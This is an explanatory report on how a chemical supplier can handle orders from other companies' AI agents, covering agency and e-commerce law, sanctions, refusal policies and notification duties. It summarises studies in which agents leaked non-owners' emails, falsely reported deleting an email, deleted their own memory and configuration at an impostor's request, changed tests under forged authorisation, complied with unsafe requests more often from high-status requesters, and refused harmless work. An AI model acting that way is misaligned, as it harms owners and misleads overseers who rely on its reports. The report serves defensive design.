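A request that passes through several agents should also not gain permissions along the way. Suppose an events company may order up to five drums through the hotel group, while the hotel group's own agent may order up to twenty. If the events company's agent asks for twenty, the hotel group's agent might forward the request under its own permission. AGNTCY plans a form of authorisation in which permissions could shrink at each step but not grow. Until something like it exists, the supplier has to rely on the hotel group to apply the smaller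 limit.

### When the law lets a company rely on an agent

In an ordinary sale, the law of agency determines when a person can commit a company to a deal. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, distinguishes actual from apparent authority. An agent has actual authority if its principal, the person or company it acts for, has led it to reasonably believe that it may act. The seller usually can't see the dealings between the principal and the agent.

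Apparent authority protects the seller in that situation. Under section 2.03 of the Restatement, it exists if the seller reasonably believes that the agent has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did. The agent's own claim isn't enough, so someone who only tells the supplier that she buys for the hotel group has no apparent authority. She may have it if the group made her its purchasing manager or paid for her last ten orders without complaint.

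The calling agent's statement about the facilities manager's approval doesn't give it apparent authority, but the hotel group's own conduct might. The group published the agent's key, perhaps described it as a purchasing agent in a card, and paid its earlier invoices. These acts support a belief that the agent may buy ordinary supplies for the group's hotels.

However, it is disputed whether software can be an agent in this legal sense. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent. Chopra and White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that courts could apply agency law, including apparent authority, to software without treating it as a person. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (August 2026), Judge Smith called an AI shopping assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", but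 he was interpreting a law against computer hacking. The law firm Shumaker notes that the ruling didn't set a universal rule for attributing AI agents' actions.

The supplier may prefer to view the hotel group's AI agent as a tool, because an order from it then looks more like one from the group's own faulty ordering terminal, which the group can't easily disown. If the AI is a legal agent, the group can argue that it exceeded its authority.

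In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) mostly treats a program as a tool of the person who uses it. Section 14 lets two programs form a contract and calls them "electronic agents", but the act's official comments describe them as tools. The drafters foresaw that software might one day act autonomously, and left courts room to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly.

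Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which can be proved by, among other things, showing that a security procedure was effective. The supplier could therefore use its record of the signature check as evidence that the order came from the hotel group. But the order's legal effect depends on the circumstances and any agreement between the parties. A court could attribute the order to the group and still find that the supplier should have noticed a mistake.

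Section 10 covers changes and errors in transmission. Suppose the two companies have agreed that every order will carry a signed body digest, and an attacker changes two drums to twenty in transit. If the hotel group included the digest and the supplier didn't check it, the group can avoid the effect of the altered order, because the check would have revealed the change. The rule doesn't help with the forged email, which misled the agent before it sent anything. Section 10 also protects individuals who make a mistake when dealing with another party's program, but an exchange between two agents involves no such individual. The general law of mistake and the parties' contract govern the remaining cases.

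The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed surprising orders more directly in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which binds companies only where a country enacts it. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the model law attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, so an order from the hotel group's agent would count as the group's own.

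But the supplier can't rely on an action that is attributed to the hotel group if both of these conditions hold:

- The hotel group could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the hotel group did not expect it.

### Applying the rules to the new address

Under agency law, the supplier's case is weakest on the delivery address. The hotel group's past conduct supports the agent's authority to order for its hotels, but nothing the group itself has said or done connects it with this address. The supplier's case would be stronger if the agent had ordered deliveries to three new addresses in the past year and the group had paid for each one. It would be much stronger if the supplier had called the number in its customer file and a manager had confirmed this address.

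The tool view helps the supplier show that the order is the hotel group's, but it doesn't make the order look more normal. Under the UNCITRAL rule, the two companies would probably argue about both conditions. The supplier could say that forged emails are a familiar risk, so a company that lets an agent act on its email should expect an occasional bad order. The hotel group could reply that twenty drums for a private flat would have surprised any chemical supplier. The supplier can't protect itself by avoiding the question, because the rule also covers what the supplier should have known.

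If the supplier is in the EU, national contract law will probably decide the matter. The *Principles of European Contract Law*, a non-binding code written by legal scholars, have a test for apparent authority much like the Restatement's, based on the statements and conduct of the supposed principal.

Whichever of these laws applies, the supplier's safest course is to have its agent pause the order and get confirmation from the hotel group through a channel that the group's agent doesn't control. A2A supports the pause through in-task authorisation, but doesn't define what the approval covers. If the drums contain a restricted explosives precursor, the supplier must check identity again anyway because the address is new. If they contain detergent, no statute requires the supplier to get confirmation, but it would do so to be able to enforce the sale.

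### Setting limits for unknown callers

An unknown caller is harder to deal with, because the supplier can't identify a principal whose conduct it could rely on. But it doesn't have to choose between full service and a refusal. It can decide what a caller may do according to how well it has identified the caller and how hard the action would be to undo. One possible policy is:

| What the supplier knows about the caller | Easy to undo, such as a non-binding quote | Costly to undo, such as shipping detergent | Practically impossible to undo, such as shipping a restricted product or revealing a customer's orders |
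|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the request is unsigned | Allow, with a cap on requests | Small orders, paid in advance | Refuse |
| A valid signature from an unfamiliar web address | Allow, with a higher cap if the address has a good record | Small orders, paid in advance | Refuse |
| The company, but not the agent's permission | Allow | Allow to addresses the company has confirmed, within a credit limit | Hold until the company confirms |
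| The company and the agent's permission for this action | Allow | Allow within that permission | Allow after any checks the law requires |

The first two rows are nearly the same because anyone can register a new web address and sign requests under it. A stranger's signature becomes useful over time, as the supplier builds up a record of paid orders. The supplier needs to limit what all unknown callers can order together, as well as what each can order, because an attacker with a hundred addresses could otherwise order a hundred times the individual cap.

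An action can be irreversible even when little money is involved. The supplier can often recover a misdelivered pallet of detergent, but it can't take back information. If it tells an unknown agent which hotels buy pool chemicals and when the deliveries arrive, it loses no money directly, but a thief could use the answer.

For actions in the middle column, a rough calculation of expected loss can show when it is worth asking a person to check. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of orders for a new address are unauthorised, a phone call costs €15 in staff time, and a call catches nine out of ten unauthorised orders.

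| | Pallet of detergent | Carton of detergent |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the order is unauthorised | €5,000 | €150 |
| Expected loss without a call (2% of the loss) | €100 | €3 |
| Expected loss with a call (0.2% of the loss) | €10 | €0.30 |
| Reduction in expected loss | €90 | €2.70 |
| Net benefit after paying €15 for the call | €75 | −€12.30 |

The call is worth making for the pallet but not for the carton, although both orders are equally likely to be unauthorised. The call costs €15, and it has a 1.8% chance of preventing a loss (a 2% chance that the order is bad, multiplied by a 90% chance of catching it if it is). It is therefore worth making only when the loss would be more than about €833 (€15 ÷ 0.018).

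The 2% is the least reliable figure, and it will change if attackers learn the rule. If the supplier never checks orders under €833, an attacker can send ten orders for €800 each. The threshold should therefore apply to the total for an address over, say, a month. The supplier also shouldn't use such a calculation to skip a check that the law requires, such as verifying the buyer before selling certain products.

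### Requiring agents to identify themselves

A company can also make identification a condition of doing business with it. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) define an agent as software or a service that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action for a person or entity. They require an agent to identify itself at all times and include its name in every web request, in the form "Agent/[agent name]". It must answer truthfully if asked whether it is a computer. It may not imitate human typing to hide what it is, or get around measures that block agents. Amazon can restrict any agent at its sole discretion, and an agent must stay away if Amazon asks it to.

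Amazon later revised the conditions to force shoppers into arbitration. According to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it*, the revised conditions still include the section on agents. Amazon has imposed similar duties on the companies that sell through its store. It told them in a notice that their agents must identify themselves as automated, comply with a new Agent Policy and stop when asked. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* notes that these rules let Amazon restrict an agent's access but state no threshold or procedure for doing so.

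These terms require only the agent's name, which any other program could copy. A chemical supplier also needs to know which company is behind the agent and to have proof of the agent's permission. Amazon's account terms are more useful to the supplier because customers accept responsibility for everything that happens under their account or password. The supplier could similarly agree with the hotel group that orders signed under the group's web address count as the group's orders, up to a stated quantity and only for delivery to listed addresses. The supplier would then depend less on unsettled law about software agents, and the agreement would limit what a deceived agent could commit the hotel group to.

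Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows how far a company can enforce such a demand in court. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products weren't allowed in the store. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if Perplexity had identified it in the browser's user-agent string, but Perplexity didn't. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued.

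On 4 August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned that order. Both laws depend on who "accesses" a computer. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. On the evidence before the court, those servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Smith concluded that the user accessed Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. He also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

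The court emphasised that its decision was narrow. It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for a tort, or whether different facts about its control of the assistant would change the result. Smith added in a footnote that the ruling doesn't impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, Konnath (2026) reported in August in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with data on its own servers. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, describes Amazon as now relying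 on contract law instead of hacking law.

The case is still open. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, Eslinger reported that the judge had cut back the amended complaint but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

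On 20 September, without waiting for a court ruling, Amazon began blocking another agent, Meta's AI assistant Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that the assistant can't see users' passwords. Muse's users now see a message that refers to the conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The message shows a limit of enforcing identification by contract, since the customer has clearly accepted Amazon's terms but the company that built the agent may not have.

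Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The argument is reasonable for a business that has to know its buyers, but it is harder to accept from Amazon, which launched its own AI agents in 2025 and could use the same rule to keep out competitors. The Ninth Circuit thought an injunction against Perplexity would reduce consumer choice.

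The chemical supplier is in a simpler position than Amazon because it runs a service for agents and can set its server to reject any request that doesn't meet its conditions. It doesn't need a hacking law to do that, though competition and discrimination law may limit whom it can turn away. But Perplexity had a practical reason not to identify its assistant, since Amazon would have blocked it. If the supplier wants agents to identify themselves, it has to offer a benefit to those that do, such as higher order limits or payment by invoice.

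## When the receiving company must refuse a task

Some orders will fall outside whatever limits the supplier sets for each kind of caller. An order may be illegal to fill. It can also be legal but dangerous, or call for work that the supplier's agent can't do safely. Sometimes the order itself is fine, but the caller hasn't shown clearly enough who it is or what it may buy. The hotel group can often supply a missing approval within the hour, but the supplier must refuse an illegal sale even if the hotel group approves it.

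### Orders the supplier may not fill for anyone

Under Regulation 269/2014, which freezes assets over Russia's actions against Ukraine, companies in the EU may not make money or "economic resources" available, directly or indirectly, to anyone on its sanctions list. Twenty drums count as an economic resource if the buyer could resell them. A company isn't liable if it didn't know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking the rule. US authorities, however, can impose civil penalties on a company even if it didn't know it was breaching sanctions.

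The supplier must therefore check the buyer and the recipient against the lists, and a new delivery address may add a recipient it has never checked. A valid signature doesn't permit the sale if the company that signed is on a list. For explosives precursors, the supplier must also refuse if it can't complete the checks that Regulation 2019/1148 requires.

Whether a sale makes the supplier a party to someone else's crime depends mostly on what the supplier knows. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court considered defendants who had sold sugar, yeast or cans, some of which reached illegal distillers. The court held that a seller doesn't join a conspiracy it doesn't know about just because its goods help the conspirators.

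Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Direct Sales, a mail-order drug wholesaler that had frequently sold a doctor unusually large quantities of morphine over a long period. The court held that a jury could infer from these sales that the company knew the doctor was selling the drug illegally and meant to cooperate with him. It said that sellers of restricted goods such as narcotics have more reason to be suspicious than sellers of ordinary goods such as sugar. The supplier's product is restricted, so it is closer to morphine than to sugar.

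According to the trial court's opinion in *United States v. Direct Sales Co*, a narcotics agent told Direct Sales's officers in 1936 that large quantities of the company's drugs had gone into unlawful channels. The officers replied that they sold only to registered buyers on order forms and could not know what happened to the drugs afterwards. A supplier that relies on a valid signature and asks nothing else is making much the same defence.

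Still, a single odd order is far from enough for a conviction. According to case notes on Direct Sales published by TCDLA, an association of criminal defence lawyers in Texas, the evidence of the seller's knowledge must be clear, and prosecutors may not prove a conspiracy by "piling inference upon inference". The company in that case had encouraged the doctor to buy in bulk, according to the notes.

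It is less clear what a company knows when only its software has read the messages. Courts usually look at what a company's employees and officers knew, but a company can't necessarily protect itself by keeping them ignorant. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a company as having knowledge if it believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A supplier that set up its agent to delete warnings before anyone saw them might meet that test, though one that overlooked a warning probably would not.

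The receiving company can't excuse itself by saying that the request came from software. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) examines crimes that AI agents organise by hiring people. He argues that a person who knowingly helps can be guilty even though nobody can prosecute the AI agent that assigned the work.

### Orders that are dangerous or beyond the agent

The hotel group's agent might ask the supplier to save space by putting an acid descaler and chlorine bleach in one tank. The supplier may lawfully sell both products, but they give off chlorine gas when mixed. The agent might also ask how much of a chemical to add to a children's pool. That question is reasonable, but an agent built to take purchase orders shouldn't answer it.

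Some specific rules apply, such as transport rules that forbid packing certain dangerous goods together. Otherwise, the supplier's right to refuse mostly comes from contract law. An order is normally an offer, which the supplier is free to decline. But if the supplier has agreed in a framework contract to fill the hotel group's orders, refusing one may breach that contract unless it allows refusals on safety grounds. The terms under which the supplier uses its AI model may also forbid some tasks.

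If no rule or contract term requires the company to refuse a task, refusing is prudent but optional. It may still look essential afterwards, because a court in a negligence case could ask whether a careful supplier would have gone ahead.

The supplier shouldn't rely on its agent to notice when a task is too difficult. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. A level 2 agent can carry out well-defined subtasks. A level 3 agent can also recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand over to a person. The paper places the tested agents at level 2 for understanding, although they were taking actions suited to level 4, such as installing software and changing their own configuration.

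The supplier can therefore list in advance what its agent handles, such as orders, quotes and delivery times, and have the surrounding software send everything else to a person. This is safer than listing forbidden tasks, because the supplier is unlikely to anticipate every harmful request, such as one about mixing descaler and bleach.

### Callers that have shown too little

A section of the A2A specification, reproduced on a General Intelligence Systems developer page, requires an agent to reject any request it receives with missing or invalid credentials. If the supplier's contract with the hotel group allows deliveries only to listed addresses, the supplier also has a reason to refuse an order for any other address.

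Without such a rule or contract, refusing is again only prudent, and the supplier can follow the limits it has set for unknown callers.

### Whether agents refuse strangers and other agents

All of this assumes that the supplier's agent will refuse when it should. By mid-2025, researchers had reported that some models refused malicious requests from a user but carried out the same requests from another agent. Three studies from 2026 give more detail.

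*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, describes a two-week test in February in which twenty AI researchers tried to make six agents misbehave. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a human owner and could use email, the chat service Discord and the command line of its own virtual machine. The paper reports eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which an attack failed.

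The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the request didn't look openly harmful. They listed and transferred files for people who had no connection with the owner. One researcher claimed to be short of time and asked an agent named Ash for a table of recent emails. Ash sent him 124 records, mostly of emails unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine emails.

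But the agents also refused many requests. One agent would not forge the sender's address on an email, even when the researcher called it a harmless exercise. Another would not alter a bank account number directly in the stored emails. An attacker also tried more than 14 variations of hidden code, instructions inside an image and fake administrator tags, and the targeted agent rejected them all.

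The agents were better at recognising a request that looked like an attack than one about something that didn't concern the requester. This is a problem for the supplier, because an order for twenty drums based on a forged email doesn't look like an attack.

A requester's apparent rank can matter too. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (May 2026) had pairs of AI agents play people of unequal status, such as a school principal and a teacher. One agent made an unsafe request, taken from a standard test set, that the other should have refused. A GPT-5 model judged the replies, and human annotators agreed with its judgments about four times in five.

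All six models complied more often when the requester had the higher status. GPT-5 complied with 7.4% of requests from high-status requesters and 5.2% of those from low-status requesters. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, the figures were 11.5% and 8.1%. The paper gives lower figures elsewhere for Qwen and the larger Llama model, so the size of the gap is uncertain for those two.

Vijjini and colleagues also tried describing the effect to the models and telling them not to show it. GPT-5's compliance fell to 0.3% for high-status requesters and 0.2% for low-status ones, but Qwen still complied with 8.2% of high-status requests. A supplier can easily tell its agent to ignore a caller's claim to be "head of procurement", but it should test whether its model follows that instruction.

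*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, September 2026) provides the closest test of the sentence "Our facilities manager has approved this". Zhang gave three models seven software repair tasks. Each had a real bug and a faulty test that no correct repair could pass, and the instructions barred the models from changing the test. In some runs, a message falsely claimed that a person in charge had authorised the change. In others, the models read that another agent had changed the test and had either been punished or got away with it.

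| Model | Runs with forged authorisation in which the model changed the test |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with a full set of tools | 2 of 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with restricted tools | 0 of 7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, in all set-ups | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, in all set-ups | 1 of 14 |

Gemini undid its change on the next turn. None of the models changed the test because another agent had done so. With its full set of tools, Sol treated the forbidden change as a real option in five of seven runs, compared with one of seven when the tools made editing take more work. The full set also let Sol do more in general, so Zhang doesn't claim that convenience alone explains the difference.

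The wording of the instructions also affected whether a person heard about the problem. Under Zhang's own strict instructions, Fable reported the false authorisation to a human in every run. Under a different prompt, which told models to stop if they found a faulty test, it never did. If the supplier wants to hear about refused orders, it should tell its agent to report them as well as to stop.

None of these studies gives a failure rate for agents that companies have deployed. In *Agents of Chaos*, people rather than other agents tricked the agents, which had far more freedom than a sensible company would give an ordering agent. Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and didn't estimate how often failures occur. Vijjini and colleagues studied conversations without real actions, and the requests they counted as unsafe included asking for a dirty joke. Zhang's experiments had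 only a handful of runs per condition and involved no second company. None of the experiments included a signed order or an order system with fixed limits. Even without a precise failure rate, a supplier can see that the model's judgment shouldn't be its only safeguard.

### Rejecting, pausing or filling part of an order

The supplier can refuse before a task exists. Early documentation for A2A recommends answering a bad request with code 401, "Unauthorized", or 403, "Forbidden". In general web practice, 401 means the credential is missing or invalid, and 403 means the server understood the request but won't allow it. The supplier's server can send either code without passing the message to the AI model, so a caller without a credential can't use the message to influence the model.

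Once a task is open, the agent can reject it permanently or pause it. It should pause only if the caller could provide something that would change the decision.

| Problem with the order | Response | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient is on a sanctions list | Reject | Proof that the match is mistaken, or an official licence |
| The caller wants bleach and acid in one tank | Reject | A new order for separate containers |
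| The caller asks for advice on dosing a pool | Pass to a qualified employee | The employee's decision |
| The request has no valid credential | Return an error before opening a task | A valid credential |
| Nobody has confirmed the new address | Pause | Confirmation that the calling agent couldn't have produced |
| The order includes both detergent and an unapproved restricted product | Ship the detergent and hold the rest | The missing approval |

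AGNTCY explains that a request for authorisation passes back along the chain of agents until it reaches someone who can decide. The A2A specification deliberately does not define how long the permission lasts or how to revoke it. The supplier should therefore say exactly what it wants the hotel group to approve, for example "twenty drums of this product, to this address, in one delivery, by Friday". Otherwise the supplier may later treat approval for one delivery as permission for all future deliveries to that address. It should also set a deadline after which it rejects the paused order.

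Filling part of an order is useful when the parts are independent, but A2A has no "partly completed" state. If the supplier's agent marks a partly filled order as completed, the hotel group's agent may assume everything is on its way. Asking the hotel group's agent to send two separate tasks is clearer. In contract law, an offer to send less than the customer ordered is usually a counter-offer, so the hotel group may also need to accept it before there is a contract.

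Filling part of a suspicious order is a bad response to it. Direct Sales had agreed with federal officers to limit the quantity of narcotics it sold at a time. When the doctor ordered more, the company shipped the maximum and asked him to fill in a new form for the rest. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, the appeals court called this a clear violation of the spirit of the agreement. An agent that fills orders might well do the same if its only instruction is "never ship more than five drums per order".

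The receiving company should take the task's final state from the order system, not from the agent's own account. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent named Ash reported that it had deleted a confidential email, but the email was still in the owner's online mailbox. An agent could also report that it had refused an order while the warehouse was already loading it.

### What to tell the caller

According to the passage reproduced in General Intelligence Systems, an A2A server must return an appropriate error and should give information that helps the caller solve the problem. If a credential is missing, for example, the server should say which kind it needs. When an order is suspicious, though, this information can also help an attacker, who will order five drums if the supplier writes "We only ship five drums to unconfirmed addresses".

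A rejection could therefore look like this:

```
{
  "id": "7f31...c9",
  "status": {
    "state": "TASK_STATE_REJECTED",
    "message": {
      "messageId": "52d0...8a",
      "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
      "parts": [{
        "text": "We cannot ship this order. A manager at your
                 company can call our order desk and quote 4417."
      }]
    }
  }
}
```

The message is honest and gives a genuine customer a way to proceed, but doesn't reveal which check the order failed. The supplier should record the full reason internally so it can answer a complaint. If the supplier has reported the order to the authorities, a vague message also avoids warning the buyer.

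The supplier shouldn't invent an excuse such as "out of stock". If the hotel group had been deceived, it would learn nothing from the excuse, and its agent would probably take the order to another supplier. A false reason would also look bad if the two companies ended up in court.

### When the caller tries again

A refusal does little good if the caller can reword the request and get what was refused. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked an agent named Jarvis for a social security number in its owner's email, and Jarvis refused. When asked for the whole email, it sent everything, including the number, bank details and medical information.

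Starting a new conversation worked too. A researcher changed his Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed the impersonation in their existing channel because his user ID hadn't changed. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of its earlier suspicions. It accepted the false name and deleted its own memory and configuration files when he asked. An A2A caller can do something similar by opening a new task.

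Ash also announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding to people, but replied whenever someone new addressed it. It had no means of blocking messages. For a refusal to last, the supplier has to enforce it outside the model:

1. The order system records each refusal, with the company or web address, product, quantity, delivery address and reason. It also records what would change the answer.
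2. When a new order arrives, the system compares these details with recent refusals before the agent can act on it. It ignores the wording.
3. If the details match, the system holds the order unless the caller has supplied what was missing.
4. Only an employee can lift a refusal that the supplier made because of suspicion or a legal ban.
5. After repeated attempts, the server stops passing the caller's messages to the agent.

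Suppose the supplier refuses to send twenty drums to a private flat, and the caller then sends four orders for five drums each. Each order is within the limit, but the system adds up the quantities for that delivery address and holds the orders. If the caller signs the next order under a new web address, the delivery address still matches. A determined attacker can change the delivery address too, so keeping a record of past orders only makes repeated attempts slower and more expensive.

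The supplier should count a refusal against the hotel group only if the order carried the group's valid signature. Otherwise a competitor could send absurd orders in the group's name until the supplier blocked the group. Some refusals should also expire. If the supplier refused an order because a hotel hadn't opened yet, the same order may be acceptable a month later.

### A harmful job split among several companies

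Krook gives an example of a user who has an AI agent plan a terrorist attack. The agent divides the preparations into five errands and gives each to a different person. Each errand is legal, and nobody who does only one of them can see the plan. If the agent sent the errands to five companies' agents instead, each company could notice roughly this:

| Errand | What the company could notice |
|---|---|
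| Buy fertiliser | The quantity, the buyer's trade and the intended use; some fertilisers are restricted explosives precursors |
| Rent storage space | Dangerous goods that the customer declares or staff discover |
| Buy a backpack | Almost nothing |
| Find out where a major sporting event takes place | Almost nothing |
| Buy tickets | An unusual number of tickets or a suspicious payment |

Under English law's innocent agent rule, a person who unknowingly carries out part of someone else's crime isn't guilty of it. Krook cites a case in which a man poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife, who passed it to their child. The child died, and a court convicted only the husband. Krook adds that people who suspect a crime and decide not to ask questions may lose this protection, because the law can treat wilful ignorance as a guilty state of mind.

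Krook writes about individuals, but the same approach seems reasonable for companies. A company can be expected to notice what is unusual about its own part of the job, but not to guess the rest. The seller should ask why a hotel wants a tonne of fertiliser. If the shop that sold the backpack investigated every customer, it would annoy thousands of people without finding anything suspicious.

Sometimes one company receives all the parts of a task, so it has less excuse for failing to recognize the whole task. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked two agents with the same owner, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the owner reminded both to check their email, they posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug pointed out that the researcher had led each of them from a conversation about research to listing files and then to moving one. Mira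 replied that it had become comfortable with "just this small thing" and decided to refuse such requests from the researcher in future.

The chemical supplier can make this kind of comparison much more reliably if it keeps a shared order record, which lets it check whether one buyer has spread an order across several of its agents or branches, or over several weeks. Companies have no general duty to pool such information with each other, and privacy and competition law limit how much they can share. The company that operates the calling agent, and perhaps the company that provides its model, are best placed to recognise a split job because they may see all five errands. Even they can miss it if the user divides the work among several agents. Zhang cites research in which spreading an attack over several agents weakened monitors that each watched only one agent.

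### The case against refusing too readily

A supplier that refuses every doubtful order will mostly turn away honest customers. In the earlier invented example of a pallet of detergent, 2% of orders are unauthorised, each of these loses the supplier €5,000, and a €15 call catches nine out of ten of them. The same figures can be applied to 100 orders for new addresses, assuming the supplier makes €400 on each good order.

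| Policy | Profit on good orders | Expected loss on bad orders | Cost of calls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship everything | €39,200 | €10,000 | €0 | €29,200 |
| Refuse everything | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Call before shipping | €39,200 | €1,000 | €1,500 | €36,700 |

Refusing everything is the worst policy here, worse even than shipping without any checks. For detergent, an agent that refuses whenever it is unsure just loses sales. But the table leaves out harm to other people. One bad delivery of a restricted chemical could do far more than €5,000 of damage, mostly to people who had no part in the sale.

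Agents can also refuse the wrong things, so a high refusal rate does not show that an agent is careful. When a researcher asked Doug to arrange a meeting with its owner, Doug treated the request as suspicious and declined, but revealed the owner's private email address in its reply. After another researcher blamed Ash for a breach of privacy, Ash kept apologising and offering more concessions. It agreed to leave the server and stopped answering people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

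Refusals may also be discriminatory. US law forbids racial discrimination in making contracts, and EU law forbids it in the supply of goods and services to the public. Even if an agent's rules don't mention race, treating a foreign-sounding name or a poor neighbourhood as suspicious may have the same result as a rule that does. The EU's geo-blocking regulation also limits when a seller may turn away customers, including businesses that buy for their own use, because of their nationality or location within the EU. A seller doesn't have to deliver to every EU country, but where it does deliver, it generally has to let customers from elsewhere in the EU buy on the same terms as local customers.

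Competition law usually lets a company choose its customers. A dominant company has less freedom, because refusing to supply can, in limited circumstances, be an abuse of its position. Suppliers of any size can break the law by agreeing to refuse a customer. A shared list of "untrustworthy" agents could become evidence of such an agreement, especially if it included a new competitor's agents.

A shared list can also spread false accusations. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher posing as the owner of an AI agent, Ash, invented a violent threat by a named person and asked Ash to warn everyone. Ash emailed everyone on its contact list, and people in the laboratory began receiving the message within minutes. The supplier can safely share refusals among its own agents, but should be much more careful about sending accusations to other companies.

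These are good reasons to refuse consistently, but they don't justify shipping the twenty drums. The supplier can write down criteria based on the product, quantity, address and missing evidence, and apply them to every customer. It can also check its refusals for patterns that the criteria don't explain. If it pauses an order instead of rejecting it, an honest customer has to wait but can still buy the product.

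An honest customer also needs a way to prove the supplier wrong. In another test in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both were right not to believe him. But they checked his claim by asking the Discord account he said the impostor controlled, and they rejected every other proof he offered. An owner who really had lost his accounts would have had no way to convince them. The hotel group would be in the same position if the supplier blocked the group's agent and accepted explanations only from that agent.

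## How to reach the person who oversees the calling agent

Even if the supplier holds the order for twenty drums, the hotel group's agent may still act on the forged email and place the same order with another supplier. The hotel group's overseer can stop the agent, but may not know that anything is wrong. The supplier can send the overseer a notice, which is a message about a suspicious, refused or harmful request.

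### Whether the supplier has to send a notice

No general law requires a company to warn another company that the other company's agent is misbehaving. Most reporting duties require telling someone else. Incident reports under the AI Act go to providers and authorities, and reports of suspicious precursor sales go to a national contact point. A2A requires the called agent to answer the caller, but not to find a person.

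The EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity comes a little closer. It covers medium-sized and large companies that make or distribute chemicals. Where applicable, they must tell recipients of their services how to protect themselves from a "significant cyber threat" that may affect them. One forged email to one customer is probably not severe enough to count, and it is debatable whether somebody who buys drums of chemicals receives a "service".

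A contract is the simplest way to create a duty. The hotel group and the supplier could agree that the supplier will phone a named manager within four hours of holding an order for a restricted product. The hotel group would have to keep the name and number current.

### When the called company handles personal data for the caller

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains the clearest legal duties to notify the other company. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf.

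Suppose the hotel group's agent sends a marketing firm's agent a guest list and asks it to email everyone an offer, then asks it to select guests by the medical notes in their spa bookings. The hotel group is the controller and the marketing firm is its processor. Under Article 28(3), the firm must immediately tell the hotel group if it thinks an instruction breaches the GDPR or other EU or national data protection law. The duty doesn't cover instructions that break other laws, such as tax law.

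The article refers to the processor's "opinion", but a firm whose agent carries out every instruction without passing doubtful ones to an employee may never form one. The firm would be unwise to treat this as a way around the duty, because a processor must also give sufficient guarantees that its processing will comply with the GDPR.

Article 33(2) requires a processor to notify the controller of a personal data breach without undue delay after becoming aware of it. This includes accidental breaches, such as the marketing firm's agent sending the guest list to the wrong company. The firm must tell the hotel group even if it considers the breach minor, because the hotel group has to assess the risk. Unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, the hotel group must notify the data protection authority, normally within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach.

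The chemical supplier isn't usually a processor. It uses the facilities manager's name and the delivery address to fill its own orders and meet its own legal duties, so it is a controller of that data. But one company can have both roles:

| What the called company does | Its role | Does the GDPR require it to tell the calling company? |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the hotel group's guests on the group's instructions | Processor | Yes, about instructions it thinks breach data protection law and about data breaches |
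| Uses the same guest list to advertise its own products | Controller for that use | Not under these two articles |
| Takes a chemical order with a contact name and address | Controller | Not under these two articles |
| Also hosts the hotel group's staff training records | Processor for those records | Yes, but only about those records |

So neither article requires the supplier to tell the hotel group about the twenty drums. If the supplier's own order records leak, its main duty is to notify the data protection authority and, if the risk is high, the people in the records.

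### Whether telling the agent counts as telling the company

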